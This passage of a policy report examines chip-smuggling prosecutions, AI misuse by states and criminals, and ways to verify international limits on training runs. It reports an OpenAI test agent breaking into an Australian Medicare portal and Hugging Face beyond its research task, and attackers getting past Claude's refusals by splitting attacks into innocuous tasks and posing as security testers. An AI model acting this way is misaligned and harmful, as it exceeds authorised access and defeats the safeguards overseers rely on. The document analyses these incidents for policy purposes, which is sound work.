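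It is less clear whether the penalties are high enough. Hsu's company faced a maximum fine of twice its gross gain. If a smuggler had a 23% chance of paying such a fine, the expected cost would be less than half his gain. Deterrence therefore depends mostly on the threat of prison, and a smuggler may be willing to risk a year in prison for a share of a deal worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

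The buyers face much less legal risk. In the Gatekeeper case, prosecutors allege a conspiracy with employees of a Hong Kong shipping company and a Chinese AI company, but the Justice Department's announcement lists no charges against them. Selling the smuggled chips within China is legal. Arresting a trader in Texas does not recover the chips he has already delivered, and another trader can supply his customers.

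Prosecutions also come too late to stop a training run. At least $510 million worth of Super Micro servers allegedly went to China in April and May 2025, and prosecutors unsealed the indictment the following March. A training run as long as Llama 3.1's could have finished four times in that period. Lui was arrested about two years after many of the shipments in his case.

The government has also changed what it is trying to stop. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) notes that the government announced Operation Gatekeeper on the same day that Trump opened the Chinese market to the H200. Two months earlier, Hsu had pleaded guilty to smuggling H200s and other chips. Legal sales reduce the profit from smuggling, but they do so by giving Chinese developers some of the computing power that the controls had denied them.

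American manufacturers may be better targets for prosecution than traders, because manufacturers cannot flee and have far more to lose. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, long denied that anyone was diverting the company's chips to China. At the Senate hearing, he admitted publicly for the first time that smugglers were taking them there, but said that Nvidia followed the law and could not control the whole supply chain (WKYU, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026)). In November, 15 security and AI policy experts asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia had "deliberately blinded itself" to violations (*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026)).

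Nvidia has not been charged, but it responded to pressure faster than the government acted. It stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, the month after Commerce asked for its records. Commerce took another 17 months to blacklist Megaspeed.

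## Misuse of AI models by states and criminals

Governments use export controls to keep chips away from people who might train a frontier model. The controls do little to stop someone from misusing an existing model, because misuse takes only an account with the company that runs the model or a downloaded copy of its weights.

### What a developer can see and do

OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies keep the weights of their best models on servers they control, so every request passes through their systems. Automated filters flag suspicious traffic, and investigators look into the worst of it. If they find an attack, the company can close the accounts, warn the targets and inform the police.

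Closing an account is faster than prosecution because the company doesn't need a warrant, a trial or the user's real name. It is also a very light punishment, since the user loses a subscription and can try again under another identity or with a competitor's model.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that they had broken into a handful of them.

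The hackers built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate individually, and the hackers posed as security professionals testing a client's defences. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The model's output was often unreliable, including passwords that did not work and "discoveries" that were already public, so the hackers had to check everything.

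Anthropic eventually detected the hackers through their sustained activity. It spent the next ten days mapping the operation, closing accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. Its report gives no start date, so the hackers may have been active for days or months before they were detected. They also seem to have passed their access to some networks on to other teams, and closing an account does not remove an intruder who is already inside a victim's network.

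Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. Anthropic did not name the victims, publish technical traces that other companies could search for, or explain why it blamed the Chinese state. It may have had good reasons, since victims often want confidentiality and hackers can study published traces to learn what to hide. But it also had a commercial interest, because it used the report to recommend Claude for defending against such attacks. The account is plausible, but other governments would need more evidence before accusing China.

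No prosecutor is known to have charged anyone over the campaign, though an indictment could be sealed. It is also still early for such a case, since American prosecutors indicted Xu Zewei more than two years after the intrusions they accuse him of.

Anthropic has since reported on many more groups. Malpedia, a reference site on malicious software, lists 37 group labels for Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, compared with one for the GTG-1002 report. Misuse may have grown, or Anthropic may have become better at finding it.

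### Models that nobody can switch off

A developer can monitor only its own models. SlashGear's *How Hackers Used A Popular AI* describes an attack on Mexican government systems that began in December 2025 and lasted more than a month. Claude refused to help at first, but the attackers got past its refusals, and they used ChatGPT when Claude didn't give them what they needed. They took 150 gigabytes of data, including 195 million tax and voter records, according to Gambit Security, an Israeli company that analysed the attack. Anthropic and OpenAI could each see only the part of the attack that ran on its own model.

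SlashGear also mentions a Russian-speaking attacker with little technical skill who compromised more than 600 firewall devices using Claude and a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them privately. It is unclear whether this attacker did, but if so, DeepSeek had no account to close and no record of his requests.

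When someone misuses a model on their own hardware, police must rely on traces the crime leaves elsewhere. In 2024 a federal grand jury in Wisconsin indicted Steven Anderegg for using Stable Diffusion, an image model with public weights, to make obscene pictures of children. Investigators learned of him because Instagram reported images he had sent through its service. If he had kept them on his own computer, investigators might never have found out. In February 2025 a judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images, citing a right to possess obscene material privately at home, but let the other charges stand. The government appealed.

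### Criminals within reach and hackers abroad

Existing criminal law can usually deal with a person who uses AI to commit an ordinary crime. In February 2025 Tokyo police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 who had allegedly broken into Rakuten Mobile's systems to obtain phone lines and resell them. Police said the boys had used ChatGPT to improve their program. The charge was unauthorised access, which is a crime whether or not AI helps write the code.

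Penalties for conventional hacking indicate what such offenders risk as adults. In September 2026 a court sentenced Cameron John Wagenius, a 22-year-old former American soldier, to 70 months in prison for conspiring to hack telecommunications companies and extort money from them. He must also pay $294,978 in restitution, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Soldier Sentenced for Hacking and Extortion Scheme* (2026).

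The requests that users send to hosted models are also a dated, written record of what they wanted to do, which makes intent easier to prove. Payment details and internet addresses may help to identify them.

State hackers leave the same evidence, but prosecutors can do little with it if the hackers stay out of reach, as most of those charged so far have. The American government often attacks the hackers' equipment instead. In August 2026 it disabled two hacking platforms run by a company in Nanjing whose clients it said included China's civilian intelligence agency and army. The company's infrastructure had helped hackers enter sensitive networks since at least 2018, according to Hindustan Times' *Chinese hackers broke into US Justice Department, NASA, Senate and more*.

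The Justice Department had to correct its own account of that case within two days. *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department first described the Senate, the Federal Reserve and NASA as victims. The revised announcement called them targets and said the hackers had breached only some of the organisations. Mistakes like this make it easier for an accused government to dismiss the rest of the evidence.

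### The break-in at an Australian health portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while doing an ordinary research task on medical spending for an internal OpenAI test. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

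| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency that runs Medicare confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
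| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI said it found no sign that the agent had seen patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct consequences minor. But the Australian government had not noticed the intrusion. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the intrusion might have gone undiscovered without the company's email.

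After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began a review of past agent activity, during which it found the incident. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving its agents, and was spending over $500,000 a day on the review. Anthropic's agents have also entered other organisations' systems, though Anthropic told the hearing that it knew of no cases involving Australian government websites.

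### Why laws against hacking fit badly

Legislators wrote most hacking laws with human intruders in mind, who know they lack permission. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), explained why the Australian offence of unauthorised access to restricted data is hard to apply to AI agents. An agent is not a legal person, so in law it cannot intend or know anything. Prosecutors would have to prove the operator's intent or knowledge, which Hattie thought would be very difficult if the operator had neither directed nor foreseen what the agent did.

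In deliberate attacks such as GTG-1002, the intent is obvious but prosecutors cannot reach the culprits. In the Medicare case, OpenAI admits what its agent did, and a company executive flew to Sydney to answer questions. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company meant the agent to enter the portal, although its staff had asked only for facts about medical spending.

OpenAI's lack of intent does not fully excuse the break-in. Dana McKay, a computing academic in Melbourne, said it was disingenuous to call the agent "misaligned" when developers program such models to overcome obstacles. A break-in is a foreseeable result of training an agent to find a way around every barrier. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said OpenAI could simply have disconnected the test computer from the internet, and he called for Australia to prosecute.

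Australian law also allows a court to attribute intent to a company whose corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Such a culture would be hard to prove for the Medicare break-in, which happened a month before the one at Hugging Face. It would be easier to prove against a developer that had seen its agents break into several organisations and still gave them unrestricted internet access.

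### Inquiries without charges

Albanese promised in September to seek advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the police, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). The Australian Federal Police later told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not begun investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The article also says that the agent broke no current law, but no court has ruled on that. Reporters asked Albanese in November whether OpenAI had avoided charges for this reason, and he did not answer directly (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)).

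On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations from a review of the incident and accepted them all, but it did not publish the findings behind them. One is that officials consider a new "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply to a company that develops a model which "engages in harmful conduct" if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Australia already has an offence of this kind for companies whose employees or agents bribe foreign officials.

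Under such a law, prosecutors would no longer have to prove the company's intent, only that its precautions were inadequate. The verdict would depend on which precautions count as reasonable. Nobody can say with much confidence today, because safe methods for testing powerful agents are still developing. A regulator's published standards would help both the court and the company.

The Australian government also plans a regulator that could impose large penalties and require independent evaluation of models. Ministers expect to introduce the legislation in 2027. Walsh doubts that fines can be large enough to matter to such wealthy companies, and wants the people in charge to be criminally liable.

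An official of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving intent, but it can't bring criminal charges itself. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the intrusions may not be its main subject.

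### Whether monitoring can deter a state service

State hackers who stay at home face almost no risk of prison, so the penalty term in the deterrence formula is close to zero. What remains is the chance, q, that the developer stops an attack in time, and the attacker's own costs. If G is the gain from a successful attack and c is the cost of attempting one, the attempt is not worth making when

(1 − q) × G < c

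If an attempt costs 5% of what success would be worth, developers can deter attackers only by stopping more than 95% of attempts. If AI reduces the cost to 0.5%, they have to stop more than 99.5%. As attacks get cheaper, developers therefore need better monitoring to maintain the same deterrence.

The GTG-1002 case suggests developers are well short of this. If "a handful" of successful intrusions means five, the hackers got into about 17% of their targets. Some of the other attempts may have failed for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's monitoring.

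A spy service probably worries more about exposure than about losing its accounts. Hackers who use an American company's model leave their targets, instructions and results on its servers, where investigators can read them and pass them to American intelligence. A careful service would keep its most sensitive work off such models and run an open-weight model on its own machines. GTG-1002's software connected Claude to its tools through an open standard, so the group could probably replace the model without rebuilding the software. Monitoring may therefore affect which model a state uses more than whether it attacks, but it is still worthwhile as long as the alternatives are less capable.

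As in earlier hacking cases, a threat of sanctions would probably influence the government more than charges against its hackers. But allies would want to see the evidence before joining in, and a developer's unsupported report is unlikely to satisfy them.

### What compulsory reporting would add

Outside the European Union, developers mostly decide whether to report an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that notification was currently voluntary and that they would welcome a law requiring it, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*. Albanese has said reporting will become mandatory, but the review only asks officials to consider it and, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), sets no start date.

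If OpenAI had been required to report the Medicare incident within 72 hours of recording it, the government would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the break-in. A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident doesn't make the company look for incidents. A duty to monitor agents while they run would have saved more time.

Governments also need someone to receive the reports. OpenAI's email went unread for almost 36 hours, and the country's AI Safety Institute heard of the incident only after nine days. Such delays could be harmful when a report reveals a flaw that other attackers can use. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours.

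An agency would help against deliberate misuse mainly by combining information from different developers. With reports from both Anthropic and OpenAI, it might have recognised the attack on Mexico as a single operation. It could also compare developers' records with its own intelligence, which would give prosecutors and allied governments stronger evidence than a company's public statement.

Companies will report more candidly if they do not expect to be punished for what they disclose. The Australian review suggests legal protection for prompt disclosures, similar to existing rules that limit how agencies can use what companies tell them about cyber incidents. If the protection is too broad, a company could escape liability for serious negligence by reporting it quickly. Protecting only the report, while leaving prosecutors free to gather the same facts elsewhere, would largely prevent this.

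No government would use such a system to report its own hackers, and the US-China incident channel is unlikely to change that. The system would also miss attacks that use downloaded weights, because the developer would have nothing to report. The victim would have to notice the attack, and the Australian government failed to notice one for 83 days, until OpenAI wrote to it.

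## Detecting prohibited AI training from outside

A frontier training run is easier to spot from outside than misuse, because rivals can look for the chips, the building and the power supply. How much they could verify without an international inspectorate depends largely on the size of training run a treaty prohibits, because smaller runs leave fewer signs.

### How big a forbidden run would be

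When Meta trained Llama 3.1, each H100 chip performed about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the number of chips N for a run of F operations in D days is

N = F / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 × D)

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100 chips. Each chip draws 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that, so the site needs about 40 megawatts.

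| Training run in FLOP | H100 chips for 100 days | Megawatts | Rules at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 | Two treaty proposals would ban larger runs |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 | Duties begin in California |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 | Duties begin in the EU; one proposal would ban larger runs |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 | The strictest proposal would ban larger runs |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce limits on AI hardware, compares the proposed bans, among others. Newer chips do more work per watt than the H100, so a run on current hardware would need fewer chips and less power than the table shows.

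### Satellites, power records and chip sales

A government can photograph a rival's data centres without permission and can usually identify them by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled machines to remove about 10 megawatts of heat, and these are unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or a hotel, and one with 100 has nothing distinctive visible from outside.

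Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres with at least about 10,000 H100s. They rely on a single test, in which image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better. On this evidence, satellites would probably reveal the site of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run but not the site of a 10²⁴ FLOP run.

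Thermal images can show that a site is giving off heat, but not what its chips are doing, because a data centre produces heat whether it is training a model or answering users' questions. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325, and companies have built many more since.

Electricity records are also an unreliable way to identify data centres. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, unlike most offices and shops, but so do aluminium smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. The records belong to the local power company, so a rival would need its cooperation or a spy. A 0.1-megawatt load would not stand out among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

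Chip sales are a better starting point, because few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres. But China makes its own AI chips, and outsiders could not track those from the factory without its consent.

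Tracking new chips does not locate the ones already sold. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but it has identified the buildings that house only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If those chips were as powerful as H100s, they could support about 35 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. They are probably scattered among many owners, but a treaty's first inventory could miss that many chips, and smuggling makes the inventory even harder.

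### Spies and whistleblowers

Engineers who work on a training run know its purpose, which satellite images cannot show. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, lists whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence among its verification methods. All three have precedents and need no new technology. Their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

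The Soviet germ programme suggests caution about relying on defectors. At its estimated rate of one senior defector in 490,000 person-years, a team of 300 people working for 100 days would have about one chance in 6,000 of producing one. AI engineers travel more freely, change employers and talk to colleagues abroad, so the real chance is surely higher. It would be lowest in a military project that chose its staff for loyalty.

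Spies can also intercept messages or break into computers. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues doubt that this would let a government reliably and continuously track every computation in a rival's data centres. They see satellites and intelligence mainly as a check on declarations, since a government that leaves a site off its list has to worry that the other side knows about it. An accuser may also be unable to show its evidence to anyone else, as happened with the Russian 9M729 missile.

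### Inspectors inside a data centre

The simplest form of access is for the other party to declare its data centres and let inspectors in. Inspectors could count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras to make sure no chips are removed. Scher and Thiergart think these visits could begin almost immediately with current technology. MIRI's *Summary* of their report compares them to inspections under the START nuclear treaty. No agreement between governments currently provides for such visits to data centres.

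A rival might doubt whether China's regulators could make such a system work. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges that these regulators often lack independence but notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects civil nuclear sites in China alongside the national authorities.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientific advisers, says that reports by developers do not replace outside checks. Some governments might instead ask cloud companies to report suspicious customers, as banks report suspicious payments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that this would miss data centres whose owners use the chips themselves.

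Counting a data centre's chips shows only what it could do. To learn more about what it has done, inspectors can use compute accounting, in which the owner logs everything the chips run. The inspectors repeat a sample of the logged work to see whether they get the same result, then check whether the unexplained chip time is too short for a forbidden run.

A data centre with 100,000 H100s provides 10 million chip-days in 100 days. A 10²⁶ FLOP training run would use 29% of them, and a 10²⁴ FLOP run would use 0.29%. To rule out the smaller run, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.7% of the chips' time.

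The same difference affects random checks. If the owner has logged the forbidden run as permitted work, and repeating any part of it would expose the lie, ten checks would catch the 10²⁶ run 97% of the time but the 10²⁴ run only 3% of the time. Catching the smaller run 94% of the time would take about 1,000 checks.

Repeating the work also requires the owner's code and data, which the owner most wants to protect. The two sides would need a computer that both trusted not to leak them, and none exists yet. Scher and Thiergart describe a less intrusive option that limits the connections between groups of chips. Chips in a group of 128 could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The slow connection would be fast enough to send text to users but too slow to share the much larger updates needed to train a model across many groups. Inspectors would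 have to examine and monitor the cables but would not need to see any code.

### Devices that record what chips do

Monitoring devices could give inspectors more detail while exposing fewer secrets. Some would be built into AI chips. Leading chips already offer "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted while a program runs and can prove to an outsider which program it was. The feature was designed for business customers, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand a determined government. If the government's engineers extracted a chip's secret key, they could forge the chip's reports.

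Adding new functions to chips would take years, and a rival would also have to trust the company that made the chips. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can check the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. China would have reason to suspect a monitoring circuit designed by Nvidia, and the United States would have similar doubts about one from Huawei.

Devices outside the chip avoid some of these problems because they can be simple enough for both sides to examine, and engineers could fit some of them to existing hardware. A network tap records the data that chips exchange, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Power meters and other sensors help inspectors estimate how much computation took place. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install. Scher and Thiergart expect that one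 tamper-resistant design could be developed and tested in less than two years. No one has yet tested either estimate in practice, and governments would still have to agree on who makes the devices.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI chips without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The method provides raw evidence of what known chips have done, but does not address how to find undeclared ones.

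To keep the recorded data secret, Harack and colleagues suggest a check in four steps:

1. A device in the data centre computes a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, from the program and data in use. The code reveals nothing about them, but any later change to them would no longer match it.
2. The owner takes the program and data to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and guard together.
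3. The neutral computer confirms that they match the commitment.
4. It runs tests that both sides have approved and releases only the result, such as whether a training run stayed below the limit.

An article on Lawfare suggests that this kind of computation could let the United States and China verify a treaty without revealing their secrets. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly argues that cryptography can already prove that something happened without exposing a model's weights. That is true of the mathematics, but the proof is only as reliable as the hardware that produces it, and a government that owns the building that houses it has plenty of time to attack that hardware.

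### What the main studies conclude

Harack and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that make the problem hard. They assumed that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that the computation needed for a given capability may fall quickly. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty may have to cover in detail.

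Even so, they judged that governments could verify rules on data-centre computing after five years of serious effort, though not today. Sharing knowledge or pooling resources would be easier to verify, while rules on AI in weapons would remain very hard. They also stressed that nothing would happen without political will.

Baker and colleagues divide the task into four questions. Did the declared models come from the declared training? Do those models meet the rules? Has the owner accounted for all the work of its known data centres? Does it have any hidden ones? They propose six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle answer all four:

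| Layer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on chips | Most detailed record | Unsolved technical problems; untrusted suppliers |
| Network taps | Can go on existing chips | The best versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Can go on existing chips | Need a trusted computer for analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready soon | Depend on staff loyalty |
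| Interviews with staff | Ready soon | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Needs no permission | Hard for others to verify |

If each layer independently had a 50% chance of catching a violation, six layers together would catch it 98% of the time. But the layers may fail together, because a government that controls a secret site can keep out the taps, the meters and the interviewers, leaving only intelligence and whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues study only uses of thousands of chips over several months, and say that violators will probably be able to circumvent the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

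In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describe three complementary approaches to the problem, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They start by turning broad goals into specific claims that someone can check. They conclude that the methods vary in maturity, and that the two countries would need to do more research and testing, and consult officials and companies, before they could agree on arrangements. The paper's main value may be to give researchers in both countries a common list of options to discuss.

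### How efficiency gains erode a limit

A FLOP limit is a rough substitute for a limit on what models can do, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the computation needed falls by a factor of g each year, the time t for a hundredfold saving is

t = ln 100 / ln g

If the compute needed to train a given model fails to a third of its previous level each year, it will fall a hundredfold in 4.2 years, or in 2.6 years if it falls to a sixth. A model that needs 29,000 H100s and 40 megawatts today would then need about 290 H100s and 0.4 megawatts, even if hardware did not improve.

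Koopmanschap and Barten define a method's "enforcement breaking point" as the size below which it stops working. For satellites, this is about 10,000 H100s. The 29,000-chip run in the example would fall below that size after about a year at the threefold rate, or after seven months at the sixfold rate.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: watching known chips, bringing new chips under control, and finding hidden ones. As the threshold falls, the first two become more expensive but remain possible, because inspectors can monitor each chip separately. The search for hidden chips fails first. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think monitors can rule out an actively hidden site with as many as 100,000 H100s, although a site that large would be difficult to conceal. Their study covers only technical feasibility and leaves open how the United States and China would check each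 other's enforcement.

Governments could lower the limit as efficiency improves, but this would bring it closer to the size of training runs that monitors cannot detect. They could also restrict research into more efficient training, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores. This would be harder to check, because work on a new method can begin with a few people and a modest number of chips. A ban on large runs might slow efficiency gains by making new methods harder to test at full scale, so the rates of improvement in the example may be too high for a world with a treaty.

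As the number of chips grows, a violator could hide more of them and finish a prohibited run sooner. A 10²⁶ run would take about 290 days on 10,000 hidden H100s and 145 days on 20,000. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this effect mathematically. During a pause, the most advanced permitted models stay the same while computing power grows, so a secret project can catch up with them sooner and leaves its rival less time to respond. Cooperation remains possible as long as each country gains at least as much from the agreement as it loses from the monitoring needed to deter cheating. In one worked example, that lasts until month 18.9. The figure depends on the example's assumptions, but monitoring that was adequate when a treaty began could become inadequate without anyone breaking the rules.

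### Who would do the checking

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that building superhuman AI under current conditions would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Two existing models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, were trained with four or five times as much compute as the ban would allow, though people could keep using models already trained.

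According to Koopmanschap and Barten, monitoring under the draft would begin at groups of chips equivalent to 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so this threshold leaves a wide safety margin, but it also requires searching for equipment that satellites cannot find. Scher and colleagues would locate existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, and then gather them in monitored buildings.

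An American-Chinese council would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the checks. But the draft gives special support to each power's own efforts to verify compliance, which suits two governments that would not accept anyone else's assurance. If their conclusions differed, nobody would have the authority to settle the dispute, and smaller members would have to choose whom to believe.

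A secretariat staffed by both sides could reduce that problem by keeping shared logs and running the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues describe. Both governments would then see the same evidence, even if they drew their own conclusions. The Soviet-American commission of 1972 did something similar with far fewer technical duties. The secretariat's staff would need the right to publish disagreements, because if reporting a violation required both governments' agreement, either could block a report against itself.

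Another approach, proposed by Scher and Thiergart, is to make chips that can run finished models but cannot train new ones. Inspectors would then need to check the factory and the chip design instead of following every computation. According to MIRI, some existing chips specialise in running models and would probably be inefficient at training, but a determined state might still train models on them. A treaty would therefore need chips designed to prevent training, and both sides would have to be able to confirm that the design worked. The millions of chips already in use would still need to be monitored or replaced.

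All three arrangements require some access inside the other country. Without it, each side would have only satellites, trade data and spies. Those might be enough to enforce a limit of 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP for a year or two, but they could not enforce a limit of 10²⁴.

### What could follow detection

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects violations to lead to sanctions or a complaint to the UN Security Council, much as under other treaties. Either the United States or China could veto any action against itself. Finke concludes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Concern for reputation is a weak deterrent if a government thinks it would gain enough by violating the agreement.

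The other side could also leave the agreement and resume training. This would work best for a country that was already ahead. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States might keep its lead even if it discovered a 100-day Chinese run only at the end. If China discovered an American run at the same stage, it would be even further behind. China would therefore need earlier warning than the United States to feel equally safe.

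Construction of a new data centre can provide some warning of prohibited training. According to Finke, the fastest completed frontier data centre took around four months to build. He recommends the same period of notice for any country that wants to withdraw. A violator that uses an existing data centre gives no such warning.

Under some proposals, signatories would hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure and could stop its chips by withholding the keys. No such system exists, and few governments would let a rival switch off computers that their hospitals and banks might depend on. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would reduce the risk of abuse but slow the response.

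A government might instead threaten sabotage. MIRI's draft allows for disrupting a forbidden project if sanctions and other pressure fail. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals can already deter a bid for AI dominance with such threats, starting with cyberattacks and escalating to strikes on data centres. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction". It requires no treaty or inspectors, but each government has to know what its rival is doing and judge correctly when to act.

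The cost of a mistake could be a war between nuclear powers. Let r be the probability that a suspected run is real, B the benefit of stopping a real one, and H the harm of attacking an innocent site. An attack makes sense to the government considering it only when r × B > (1 − r) × H, or

r > H / (B + H)

If a government believes that losing the AI race would be as bad as a mistaken attack, it needs to be more than 50% sure that a site is breaking the rules before it attacks. If it believes that losing would be nine times worse, 10% is enough, and nine out of ten attacks on such evidence would hit innocent sites. Governments will demand less proof before they act the more decisive they think AI is.

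Evidence from outside would often be too weak to justify immediate escalation. Satellite images can show a 40-megawatt data centre, but they cannot distinguish a prohibited training run from heavy chatbot use. A sensible procedure would begin with a private question and a request for an urgent visit, and escalate only if the other side refused. Even this takes time, which is short if a training run lasts only 100 days.

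### The case against AI arms control

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue against any such treaty. They argue that American courts and agencies would make American companies obey it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They compare the violations they expect from China to German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. They also argue that China would gain from any rule that slowed everyone down, because it is behind in AI models and chips.

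They consider AI impossible to verify in any case, because the same model can draft a legal document and then a phishing campaign with no change for an inspector to notice. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, manufacturing tools, software and cloud services, and to develop AI as fast as possible themselves. According to a footnote, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing the verification argument, from ideas developed in conversation with one of the authors.

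Dodge and Hochberg are right about a model's many uses, but their point applies more to misuse than to training. Chips and power stations are physical, and enforcing a limit on large training runs does not require knowing what the model will later write. Their own plan depends on tracking the same chips. They cite smuggling and cloud rentals as ways around a treaty, but both would also undermine the export controls they prefer. A treaty could at least give inspectors access to some of the places where the chips end up.

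The Soviet Union cheated most seriously on biological weapons, where nobody could inspect, and complied better with nuclear treaties that provided for inspectors and protected monitoring satellites. This supports insisting on verification, though a small hidden data centre may be more like a germ laboratory than a missile silo.

A limit does not necessarily help the country that is behind. In Gan's model, a follower advances partly by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. If both sides stop at the current frontier, the leader therefore stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests. This holds only if the leader can detect cheating in time, so the objection that China would cheat remains.

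It is also unclear whether China wants a treaty. A social media account linked to its state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). Asked about a pause in dangerous AI development, US Vice President JD Vance said he did not know the answer, because China might not pause too. Verification is meant to address that uncertainty, but it will not persuade a government that wants to win the race regardless of what its rival does.

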